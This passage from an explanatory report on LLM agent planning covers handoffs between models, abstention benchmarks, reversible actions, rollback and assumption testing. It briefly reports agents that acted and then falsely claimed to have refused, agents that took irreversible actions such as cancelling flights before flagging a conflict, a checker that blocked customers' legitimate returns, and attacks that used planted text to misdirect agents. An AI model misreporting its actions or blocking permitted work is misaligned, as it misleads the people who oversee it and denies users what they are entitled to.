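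Lei and Huang's own method hands over the rest of the task. It adds up warning signs over the run, such as repeated or invalid actions, and switches when

q(t) = π(x) × F(R(t))

reaches a set limit. R(t) is the accumulated risk and F the estimated probability that it has reached the point where switching makes sense, given that the stronger model can do the task. The probability that it can is π(x), which the system estimates from features of the task. Because q can't exceed π, the system doesn't hand over tasks that the stronger model will probably fail too. With the 9B model, this method succeeded on 45.5% of the ALFWorld tasks at 72% of the cost of using the 27B model throughout.

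*AgentCollab* (2026) uses an intermediate design. The small model judges its own progress at each step, and when it reports that it is stuck, the large model takes over for a limited number of steps.

### What to pass on at a handoff

A model that takes over partway through a task can receive the full history, a summary or only the work done so far. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *The Handoff Tax*, using the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. They tested switches from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7, and from GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, at seven points. The earliest was the step by which 5% of the weaker model's runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended, and the latest was the step by which 50% had. The table shows averages over the tasks still unfinished at the switch.

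| What the stronger model receives | Claude, solved | Claude, cost per task | GPT, solved | GPT, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch, weaker model only | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Edited files and full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Edited files and weaker model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Original task, after discarding the work | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
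| Original task, from the start | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

Passing the full history to the stronger model recovered less than half of the quality gap between the models. For Claude, it was also more expensive than starting again, because Opus had to process Haiku's long history. Each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with a summary. The success rates for restarting are those of the stronger model working alone, which assumes that a restart leaves no trace of the earlier attempt.

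The stronger models did best without the weaker model's history, perhaps because that history contained wrong leads. The history did help when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 81.0% of the tasks with Sol's full history and 75.4% with only the edited files.

A model without the history may have to repeat its predecessor's work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points in coding tasks and had another run of the same model continue. With only the files, the successor needed a median of 99 actions and observations and 1.63 million prompt tokens, and it solved 46.4% of the tasks. With structured notes on the changes, test results and remaining doubts, it needed only 55 actions and observations and 660,000 tokens, and it solved 50.8%. With the full log, it solved 52.5% but used more tokens than with the notes. Two other successor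 models also needed less work when they had the history. None of the three successors was clearly stronger than the model it replaced, which may be why the full log did not hold them back as it did in Ganz and colleagues' experiment.

In the database merger, the planner could give a stronger model a list of the tables it has opened and the records it has changed, but leave out its argument for the email rule. *SWE-Router* (2026) reads the beginning of the weaker model's run, then either lets that model continue or restarts the task with the stronger one. Restarting the merger is possible only while both original databases exist.

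### When no handoff helps

The stronger model may fail on the same tasks as the weaker one. On 100 ALFWorld tasks that Lei and Huang used for training, the 9B model failed 78 and the 27B model failed 35 of those 78, though each model had only one attempt per task. In the GPT-5.4 handoff experiment described earlier, handing over every run still gave a success rate of only 40%.

A stronger model may also lack the information the planner is missing, such as the order histories in the merger. If the employee has asked the planner both to delete the old database and to keep it available for the auditors, better reasoning won't settle which instruction takes priority, so the planner should stop and explain the conflict.

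Sometimes an agent lacks the tools to complete its task. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 tasks by removing the tools that several models had all used to complete the original versions. Human reviewers judged about 95% of a sample to be impossible. Before starting each task, the agents had to decide whether it was feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5% of them and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped, compared with 6,000 when it went ahead and failed.

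Using a separate planner helped considerably. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of the tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% to 4.1% when it planned and another model carried out the steps. The rate was 12.6% to 17.5% with GPT-5.5 as the planner. Cheng and colleagues suggest that listing the required capabilities before calling any tool exposes any that are missing. These rates cover only impossible tasks, so a planner that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

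### Acting wrongly and abstaining needlessly

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of error with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent can safely complete one task in each pair, while the other has a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. The table shows the average score of 17 models in each of the eight scenarios. In the first five, the agent can notice the problem before it starts, but in the last three it has to discover it while working.

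| Scenario | Problem | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The request omits a necessary detail | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | The request could mean different actions | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | The instructions contradict each other | 33% |
| High stakes | The possible harm is out of proportion to the task | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | No available tool can do the job | 67% |
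| Tool failure | A necessary tool stops working | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Sources disagree about a relevant fact | 28% |
| Emergent risk | A tool's output reveals a danger | 55% |

For tasks that change the environment, a program checks whether the agent carried out the critical action, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message refuses or asks for clarification. Both checks must agree. If the task is only to produce a report or an analysis, the result depends only on the final message.

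Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 59.5% and 59.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 53.4% and GPT-5.5 at 52.5%. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 33.0%. Newer models may do better. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks but abstained correctly on only 59.1% of the flawed ones. A model's score on the sound tasks did not reliably predict its score on the flawed ones. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 91.7% on the sound tasks and 43.6% on the flawed ones.

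The two leading models got almost the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on sound tasks (90.5% right, against 76.5% for Opus) and Opus did better on flawed ones (79.0%, against 65.4%). If one task in 20 is flawed, Opus is the better choice only if acting wrongly is at least about 20 times as bad as abstaining needlessly. This comparison is rough, because some failures on sound tasks were not refusals and some failures on flawed tasks did no harm.

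In 17.8% of the runs on flawed tasks, the agent held back but never told the user why, and in 19.7% it went ahead. The most worrying failures, at 2.6%, were those in which it acted and then reported that it had refused or asked for clarification. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned evidence of it. The models refused about as often on tasks where an action would change something (63% of responses) as on the others (62%).

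### Giving the agent permission to stop

Instructions can make an agent more willing to stop. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of software bugs that had already been fixed. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Telling them to reproduce the bug first made no real difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. When the agents were also told they could abstain if there was nothing to fix, Sonnet's rate of correct abstention rose from 65.0% to 80.5%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 60.5% to 88.5%. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* proposes a similar option, letting agents quit when they lack confidence in situations where their tools could do harm.

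The same prompt made the models more likely to wrongly leave the code alone when an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly. On 150 such tasks, Sonnet's rate of this error rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, and GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. A developer who gives an agent permission to stop therefore has to test it on unfinished work as well as finished work.

### A handoff, a refusal and a wrong merge

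In the merger's invented figures, merging with a copy has an expected value of 70. Suppose that consulting a stronger model lowers that value by 2, including the effect of rereading the history, and that the stronger model never rejects a correct rule. If it can open the order histories and catches a wrong rule 70% of the time, the expected value rises to 79.2. If it has access only to the account records and catches nothing, the expected value falls to 68.

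Declining the task leaves both databases as they were, which is worth 0. This avoids the loss of 400 from a wrong merge without a copy, but gives up the expected gain of 70 from merging with a copy. If the planner can only merge without a copy, it should decline when the chance that the email rule is right is below 80%. If it can keep a copy, it should decline only when that chance is below about 22%.

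## Working in steps that can be undone

In the merger example, which uses invented figures, the planner can repair a wrong merge by restoring a copy of both databases. But restoring the copy won't undo anything outside the databases, such as emails the planner has already sent to customers about their new accounts.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of state that a system might need to restore. The first is the agent's context, the text that the model works from, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point. The second is the state of the world, which a program may or may not be able to restore, depending on what the agent has done. Restoring only the context can make matters worse. For example, if an agent is copying customers into a new database and its context is cut back to just before the copying began, it will treat the database as empty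 when it may already hold half the customers.

### Classes of actions

In April 2026, Zhai and colleagues sorted actions into four classes by their effect on the world. That November, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposed five levels, from R0 to R4.

| What undoing it takes | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | In the database merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nothing changed | Idempotent | R0, no effect | Querying the layout of a table |
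| Putting back the exact earlier state | Reversible | R1, restorable | Editing a private list of matches after saving the old version |
| A further action with an acceptable result | Compensable | R2, compensable | Cancelling a printed mailing for a fee |
| Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Restoring the sales staff's access after removing it |
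| Nothing will do it | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Deleting the old database without a backup |

Zhai and colleagues call an action "idempotent" only if it leaves the world unchanged. The name is slightly misleading because it usually describes any action that has the same effect however often someone repeats it, such as deleting a file.

The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which classification is more sensible depends on the email. A correction is probably enough if the planner told a customer the wrong date for the switch, but it does very little if the planner sent one customer another customer's order history.

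Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose the planner puts the customer list in a folder that a supplier can read, notices an hour later and removes it. The first two conditions hold, and the folder is exactly as it was. But the third may not hold, because the supplier may have downloaded the list, and restoring the folder doesn't delete the supplier's copy.

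Whether an action can be undone may depend on details that the tool's name doesn't show. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them, Chromium and Firefox restored text typed in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text typed in a rich-text editor.

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other programs. They labelled 333 of the tools as changing nothing. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. The labels are drafts that rest heavily on judgement. When Sufi used an AI model to help rate 148 of the tools, 75 ratings matched the labels and 67 were stricter.

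### When an undo destroys later work

Restoring a file exactly to an earlier version can erase work that other people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and a program restored the version saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other writer's work in all four test files. A second program first checked whether anyone had changed the file since the agent's edit, and stopped if so. A third program compared the saved, edited and current versions and removed only the agent's change, but it too had to stop when both edits were on the same line.

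Attempts to undo the agent's work in other tools also removed other people's work. In Git, a version-control program, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit and left the agent's in place. In a small database, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added to it, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started.

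In the merger, restoring Monday's copy on Thursday would delete every customer the sales staff had added since Monday. The planner therefore needs a record of those additions as well as the copy, or the staff have to stop adding customers until the merger is finished.

### What an open option is worth

Economists have a general argument for avoiding irreversible steps while there is still something to learn. It goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it for a piece of land that someone can develop now or in a second period. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved, but they will know by the start of the second period.

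Let B₁ be the benefit of developed land in the second period and B₀ the benefit of preserved land. If the land is still undeveloped, the decision-maker can choose the better use once the facts are known, which is worth E[max(B₀, B₁)] on average. A decision based on today's averages is worth only max(E[B₀], E[B₁]). The difference is the option value:

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]) ≥ 0.

Like the value of a person's answer, it can't be negative. The argument doesn't require the decision-maker to dislike risk.

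Suppose the company's auditors will say at the end of the month whether they need the old database. There is an 80% chance that they don't, in which case deleting it is worth 10 in saved fees. If they do need it, deleting it is worth −30. Keeping it is worth 0. Deleting it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, slightly better than keeping it. Waiting for the auditors and deleting it only if they don't need it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The option value of waiting is the difference, 6, so the planner should wait if keeping the database for the month costs less than that.

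If nobody is going to ask the auditors, the option value is zero and the month's fees are wasted. The OECD therefore requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility, for option value to exist. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did. A planner often learns only by acting. Leaving the records alone for a month won't show it how the email rule handles them, but merging a few hundred in a copy would, and would keep the option open.

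A copy is also useful only if someone notices the error while the copy still exists. Using the earlier figures, a copy would be worth making if that happened in more than about 8% of wrong merges. For a change that is easy to redo, such as renaming a column, making and keeping a full copy could easily be more trouble than the mistake.

### A plan in reversible steps

For the merger, a reversible plan might go like this:

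1. In a dry run, the planner lists the matches that the email rule would make, without changing any records.
2. It saves both databases and its own context.
3. It merges a small batch of customers in a copy.
4. An agent that did not do the merging checks the batch against the order histories.
5. If the batch passes, the planner merges the next one. After the last batch, it switches invoicing and mailings to the new database, and it deletes the old database only when nobody needs the option of going back.

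If the switch fails halfway, invoicing may already use the new database while mailings still use the old one. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga pattern, a method from database research, to this kind of problem. The pattern splits a long operation into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which either happens completely or not at all, and pairs each step with a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁ in that order, because later steps depend on earlier ones. The planner has to point invoicing back to the old database before it removes the new one.

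Chang and Geng give the example of agents that book a flight and a hotel separately. If the flight booking fails, the hotel booking may stay active because no agent is responsible for connecting the two. SagaLLM keeps three kinds of record outside the model's context: the data, a log of each operation with its reasoning and compensating action, and a graph of which operations depend on which. When something fails, the system uses the graph to work out what else it has to undo. Separate agents with small contexts check the critical points, since a model is unreliable at finding its own errors.

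Compensating actions don't always restore the original state. A hotel may still charge a fee for a cancelled booking, for example. The saga pattern also lets other people see the unfinished state, so customers might receive invoices from the new database before the planner detects that it has to go back. A step with no compensating action, such as the final deletion, belongs at the end of the plan, after the check. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that requesting approval after making a payment or sending a message is too late to be useful.

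Published descriptions of agent systems rarely describe checkpoints or recovery clearly. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and similar documents and found clear descriptions of tool use in 40, activity logs in 37, the placement of checkpoints in six and recovery in two. Systems may have controls that their makers don't describe. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks in *Always-On Agents*, and likewise found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it.

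### How far back to go

When a plan turns out to be wrong, the planner has to choose how much work to undo. Zhai and colleagues study this for a user who changes the request partway through. Their rule is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, go back to just before it, and continue from there. Going back further is wasteful if undoing more steps never takes less effort. The rule doesn't cover conflicts with reversible actions, so a mistaken list of matches could remain after the rollback if the planner wrote it before the point it returns to.

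They tested the rule in 1,008 runs of DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event. The user's change always contradicted the first compensable action. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Quality | Steps discarded | Undo actions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Carry on under the new request | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137,000 |
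| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 117,000 |
| Know about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77,000 |

Going back to the conflict gave about the same quality as restarting. It discarded far fewer steps but used more tokens. The token counts include those used by the scoring model, so they are only a rough guide to cost. The clearest benefit is having fewer actions to undo, because undoing each one may mean a cancellation fee or another message to a guest.

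Whether a planner should go back depends on how the user changes the request. Going back scored higher than carrying on when the user narrowed the request (2.72 against 1.92), but about the same when the user only added a requirement (3.60 against 3.63).

### Rewinding files and context together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back. The system saves the agent's context and workspace files together as a checkpoint at every model call. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks for a list of checkpoints, picks one, and writes a note about what went wrong. The system restores the files and context to that point and adds the note. It takes the earlier model replies and tool results from a log, so it doesn't resend any earlier requests.

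They tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments with 5 to 12 requirements each. When an agent submits its work, it learns from hidden tests the first requirement it has not met. A run ends when the agent fails at the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the share of assignments completed, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
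| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on, with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For GPT-5.4, restarting with notes gave more than half of the improvement. For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference between restarting and rewinding could be due to chance. But restarting was less dependable. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 78.7% to 70.8%, while rewinding raised it to 83.1%.

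In one assignment, agents had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately broken ones they were supposed to leave alone. With the wrong setting, the cataloguing program overwrote the broken files. The agent that carried on couldn't recreate them exactly. The agent that restarted recovered them each time but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed after 26 restarts. The agent that rewound to just before the cataloguing kept its repairs, changed the setting and finished.

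Both the context and the files mattered. When the system restored only the context, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the assignments, compared with 62.2% when the model carried on. When the system restored only the files, the model completed 65.9%. Without the note it completed 51.2%, probably because it repeated its mistakes.

The gains depend on having a reliable check. In MettleBench, the agent can check its work as often as it likes and see exactly which requirement it has failed. By contrast, if an agent merges two customers' records by mistake, nobody may notice until an invoice goes to the wrong place. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or tokens and don't report the resources used by the checkpoints or the extra attempts.

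The rewind also restores only the files in the workspace. It doesn't undo network requests or messages to outside services. An agent that returns to a point before it sent an email may send it again, because its restored context has no record of the first one. The note can prevent this if the agent remembers to mention the email. Waghmare and Sufi describe a system, ACRFence, that instead keeps its own record of irreversible effects and uses it to limit what a restored agent can repeat.

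### Looking for the undo before acting

A planner can also check whether a step can be undone before taking it. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person lists in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed and scores each method. An exact inverse can score up to 1, and an irreversible action scores 0. A compensating action scores w(1 − l), where w is the person's confidence in the entry and l is the share lost to things like fees. With w = 0.9 and a loss of 10%, a compensating action scores 0.81.

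Before each change, the program looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse it, given the current state of the database. The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. If the program finds no such sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the change. This check needs no extra model calls, but someone has to write the list of reversing actions.

Kang and colleagues tested this approach with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, and the two strongest lost more than 0.2. The program often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled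 to request.

Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. With one small model on the airline tasks, the full version gained 0.080, while a version that recognised no way of undoing anything, and so refused nearly every change, gained 0.087. Perhaps weak agents make so many wrong changes that blocking almost any change helps. The task score doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented, so it may undervalue a block that stopped a serious mistake.

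Asking a person before each risky step has a different drawback, which is the number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ordinary tasks. Asking before every action in class R2 or above, with an extra rule against leaking data, would have produced 1,904 requests for approval, or about 1.6 per run. A simpler rule, asking before any action that changed the world, would have produced 1,895. In attacks that used planted text to misdirect the agent, the finer classes stopped the harmful action in all 29 cases that could be traced, while the simpler rule stopped it in 18. All of the difference came from treating web pages as a possible route for leaks. Saving files beforehand, so that more changes would count as restorable, would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests.

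### Smaller steps and more checks

Splitting a task into smaller steps gives the planner more places to catch an error and less to redo when it finds one, but it also requires more checks. Suppose the planner merges customers in batches, each check takes as much work as merging 20 customers, and 0.2% of merges go wrong, independently of each other. If the planner redoes a batch once whenever it contains an error, the extra work per customer, measured in merges, is 20/n for the check plus 1 − 0.998ⁿ for the repeat, where n is the batch size. This is 2.02 for batches of 10, 0.38 for batches of 100 and 0.88 for batches of 1,000. Batches of 10 triple the total work because of the checks, and most batches of 1,000 have to be done twice.

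Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took splitting to its limit. In their system, MAKER, each agent handles a single step, and the system samples answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability

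1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of completing s steps without an error. For p = 0.99 and about a million steps, that chance is 34% with k = 3 and 99% with k = 4, which takes about four answers per step. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the system can collect the votes in parallel.

Voting on longer stretches of steps takes much more computation, because two answers match only if every step in them matches. If each agent handles m steps and has probability p of getting a single step right, the computation rises by a factor of about 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and roughly 23,000 for 1,000.

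The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Using gpt-4.1-mini and a required lead of three votes, MAKER made every move correctly. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these tended to accompany errors that recurred at the same step. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

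The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every agent received the winning strategy in its prompt, the steps were obvious, and a short description of the pegs contained everything the next agent needed. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system should find the right steps itself.

The method also works only if the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (2026) examined a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which most steps were easy but a few were hard. On the larger versions, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time at the hard steps, and they kept making the same errors, so extra votes didn't help. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, if an answer is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of success to 23%. The hard steps often differed between models, so a vote from another model may help more there than ten more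 from the same one.

Information can also be lost at each new boundary between steps. MAKER's agents had to report the new position of the disks as well as the move, because the next agent received nothing else. In the merger, an agent that compares two customer records with the same email address can't detect that 30 other records share it, which would suggest an office inbox. If the planner splits the work into single pairs, it has to pass that count along with each pair, so it must first identify the count as relevant.

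## Rewriting the plan so its assumptions can be tested

The planner would have a reason to pass on that count if the plan stated the assumption that the count could disprove. As it stands, the merger plan reads:

1. Read the layout of both databases.
2. Match the records that share an email address.
3. Copy the matched records into the new database.
4. Delete the old database.

Step 2 works only if each email address belongs to one customer, but the plan doesn't mention this. All four steps could run without an error message and still turn a married couple into one customer. A rewritten step 2 could read:

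- Assumption: an email address found in both databases belongs to one customer.
- Test: draw 150 of these addresses at random and compare the names and delivery addresses in their order histories.
- If every address belongs to one customer: merge by email address, in a copy.
- If any address clearly belongs to several people: use the slower matching method.
- If the order histories don't settle it: ask the employee, and leave those records alone until the reply comes.

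A test is useful only if its result depends on whether the assumption is true. Checking the account tables again would find the same shared addresses either way, but the order histories would probably look different if several people shared an address. The sample also has to be large enough. If 2% of the shared addresses belong to several people, a sample of 50 would miss all of them 36% of the time, and a sample of 150 about 5% of the time. The planner should schedule the test before the copying, because a failure afterwards would mean a rollback.

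In the invented figures used earlier, passing the test would raise the probability that the email rule is right from 80% to about 98%.

Researchers in classical AI planning call this a contingent plan. It includes actions that gather information and a branch for each possible result. A more general model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, updates them after each observation, and chooses actions by their expected result over the whole task. Plans of both kinds grow quickly, since a plan with n yes-or-no tests can need 2ⁿ branches. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* that the traditional solvers also need a complete, handwritten model of the task. Nobody is likely to write one for a single database merger, but a language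 model can supply a rough substitute.

### Finding assumptions in the planner's reasoning

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, built a system called PCE (Planner-Composer-Evaluator) for agents that share household chores in a simulation. Each agent sees only what is near it, and sending a message takes time that it could have spent working. Before each action, PCE calls a language model in three roles:

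1. The planner proposes an action and writes out its reasoning. It might suggest checking the bathroom cabinet because something useful could be inside.
2. The composer picks out the assumptions in that reasoning and arranges them in a tree. Each assumption has a true branch and a false branch, and the ones that matter most for the choice of action come first. The composer can add assumptions that the planner missed, such as that the partner knows where the cupcake is. The tree has at most three levels, and each path ends in one action, or leaf.
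3. The evaluator gives each leaf three scores from 0 to 1: the likelihood that the assumptions on its path hold, the gain towards the goal if they do, and the cost of the action in walking distance or message length.

The agent takes the action with the highest value of

U = likelihood × gain − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the agent is looking for the cupcake.

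| Leaf | Likelihood | Gain | Cost | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Message the partner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 |

The agent sends the message. It would open the cabinet instead if the likelihood for the message fell below 0.5, for example because the partner had just arrived.

The model estimates these likelihoods itself, and they aren't true probabilities. Different paths through one tree exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but the two in the example add up to 1.4. The formula doesn't prevent this. It also scores each leaf separately. If messaging the partner is the best action on two paths, each with a likelihood of 0.3, the likelihoods should be added to give 0.6. PCE would instead choose an action that is just as useful and takes the same effort, but is best on only one path, with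 a likelihood of 0.4.

Seo and colleagues had four experts score the same leaves on a five-point scale. The model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.91 points for likelihood, 1.10 for gain and 0.88 for cost. Seo and colleagues call this strong agreement, but if the experts had used all five scores equally often, answering 3 every time would have been off by only 1.2 on average. The extracted assumptions look more reliable than the scores. Experts judged 81% of them valid, and 77% when the planner's reasoning was vague. Paths with an invalid assumption also received lower final scores, at 2.51 against 3.63.

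### What the tree adds

The main tests compared PCE with four systems whose agents coordinate largely by sending messages. The results below, with GPT-4o mini, are averages over ten tasks on C-WAH, where two agents fetch and put away household objects.

| System | Steps to finish | Messages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 42.8 | 1.7 | 44,400 |
| PCE without messages | 45.4 | 0 | 45,500 |
| PCE's planner alone | 46.7 | 2.4 | 26,700 |
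| REVECA | 46.8 | 6.0 | 46,300 |
| CoELA | 60.4 | 9.9 | 55,500 |
| CaPo | 60.8 | 8.7 | 41,700 |
| CoTS | 64.0 | 10.2 | 44,600 |

PCE also needed the fewest steps with two other small models. On TDW-MAT, where agents carry ten objects to a destination, PCE delivered 87.5% of them with GPT-4o mini, compared with 81.3% for the best alternative. With the other two models, its lead was 8 and 3 percentage points.

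Most of PCE's advantage over CoELA, CaPo and CoTS comes from the planner, which alone was already about as fast as REVECA. Adding the tree and the scores saved another 8% of the steps but used 66% more tokens. That saving depends on λ. When λ was 0.5 instead of the 1 used in the main tests, PCE took 58.7 steps, many more than with no tree. However, without the planner, building the tree directly from the agent's notes took 56.5 steps and three times as many tokens, so the planner's reasoning seems to be a good place to look for assumptions.

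In a user study, twelve people worked with three versions of the agent. They finished in 72 steps on average with PCE, 76 with a version that never sent messages, and 114 with one that sent a message before every physical action. PCE got the highest ratings on all four questions. People trusted it significantly more than the silent version and found it significantly more useful than the talkative one. They complained that the talkative version kept interrupting their work. The study didn't include the planner alone, so it supports sending messages selectively, but not necessarily using a tree to decide when to send them.

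### How far ahead to plan

A planner can avoid building a tree by guessing the missing facts and planning all the way to the goal, or by planning only as far as the observed facts allow. Huang and colleagues compared these two approaches on 100 versions of Coin Collector, a text game with nine rooms. The agent is given the coin's location but not how the rooms connect.

A bold agent assumes a complete map, plans the whole route, and replans when the game rejects a move. A cautious agent plans only a short way ahead, such as into an unexplored room, and extends the plan after seeing what is there. Some bold agents also received priors, which are statements about what is usually true, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of the games.

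Huang and colleagues also tested two hybrids. In one, the model chooses whether to infer what is missing or plan towards a nearer subgoal. In the other, it starts boldly and becomes cautious after a set number of failed attempts. The table gives averages over DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B for plans the models wrote themselves.

| Strategy | Games solved | Failed attempts per game | Model calls per game |
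|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Bold, without priors | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Bold, with priors | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Model chooses, with priors | 100% | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| Bold, then cautious, with priors | 100% | 1.05 | 2.87 |

Nearly every game ended in success, so the main tradeoff is between failed attempts and model calls. Without priors, bold planning saved only 13% of the calls and caused many more failed attempts, while with priors it saved about 40%. Switching to cautious planning after some failed attempts removed about a third of the remaining ones and added roughly one call every three games.

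The comparison is slightly unfair to the cautious agents because they never received the priors. An agent that used the priors only to decide which door to try first might have made fewer calls without many more failures, but the experiment didn't include one.

In a version of ALFWorld with realistic room contents, the models had to rely on their own common sense. DeepSeek and Qwen again solved almost every task with either strategy, and bold planning saved DeepSeek 33% of its calls and Qwen 38%. In a test with Gemini on ten tasks, bold planning saved no calls.

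Results were less clear-cut when the model wrote a formal description of the task and a separate program computed the plan. On Coin Collector, DeepSeek's cautious version failed 1.59 times per game, almost always because the model had not updated the agent's location. Planning only over observed facts does not prevent such failures, because the model can still record those facts wrongly.

These formal descriptions also showed that the more probable a connection was according to the priors, the more often the bold versions wrote it down as a fact. This is partly because the format can only include a connection or leave it out, with no way to record a probability such as 86%. But Gemini also contradicted known facts more often with priors, 0.79 times per game instead of 0.47 without them. Sometimes it put back a probable connection after seeing that it wasn't there.

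Treating priors as facts gets riskier as a plan gets longer, just as small chances of error add up over many steps. Huang and colleagues calculated the priors in their experiment from the test games, so the priors were exactly right on average, and the experiment did not test wrong ones.

They recommend bold plans where the priors are reliable and failures do little harm, as on a familiar website, and cautious ones where failures are serious, as in a laboratory procedure. A bold agent in Coin Collector learns that its map is wrong when it walks into a wall, but a bold planner working on the merger would get no such signal and would carry on to the end of its plan.

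### When every step works and the plan still fails

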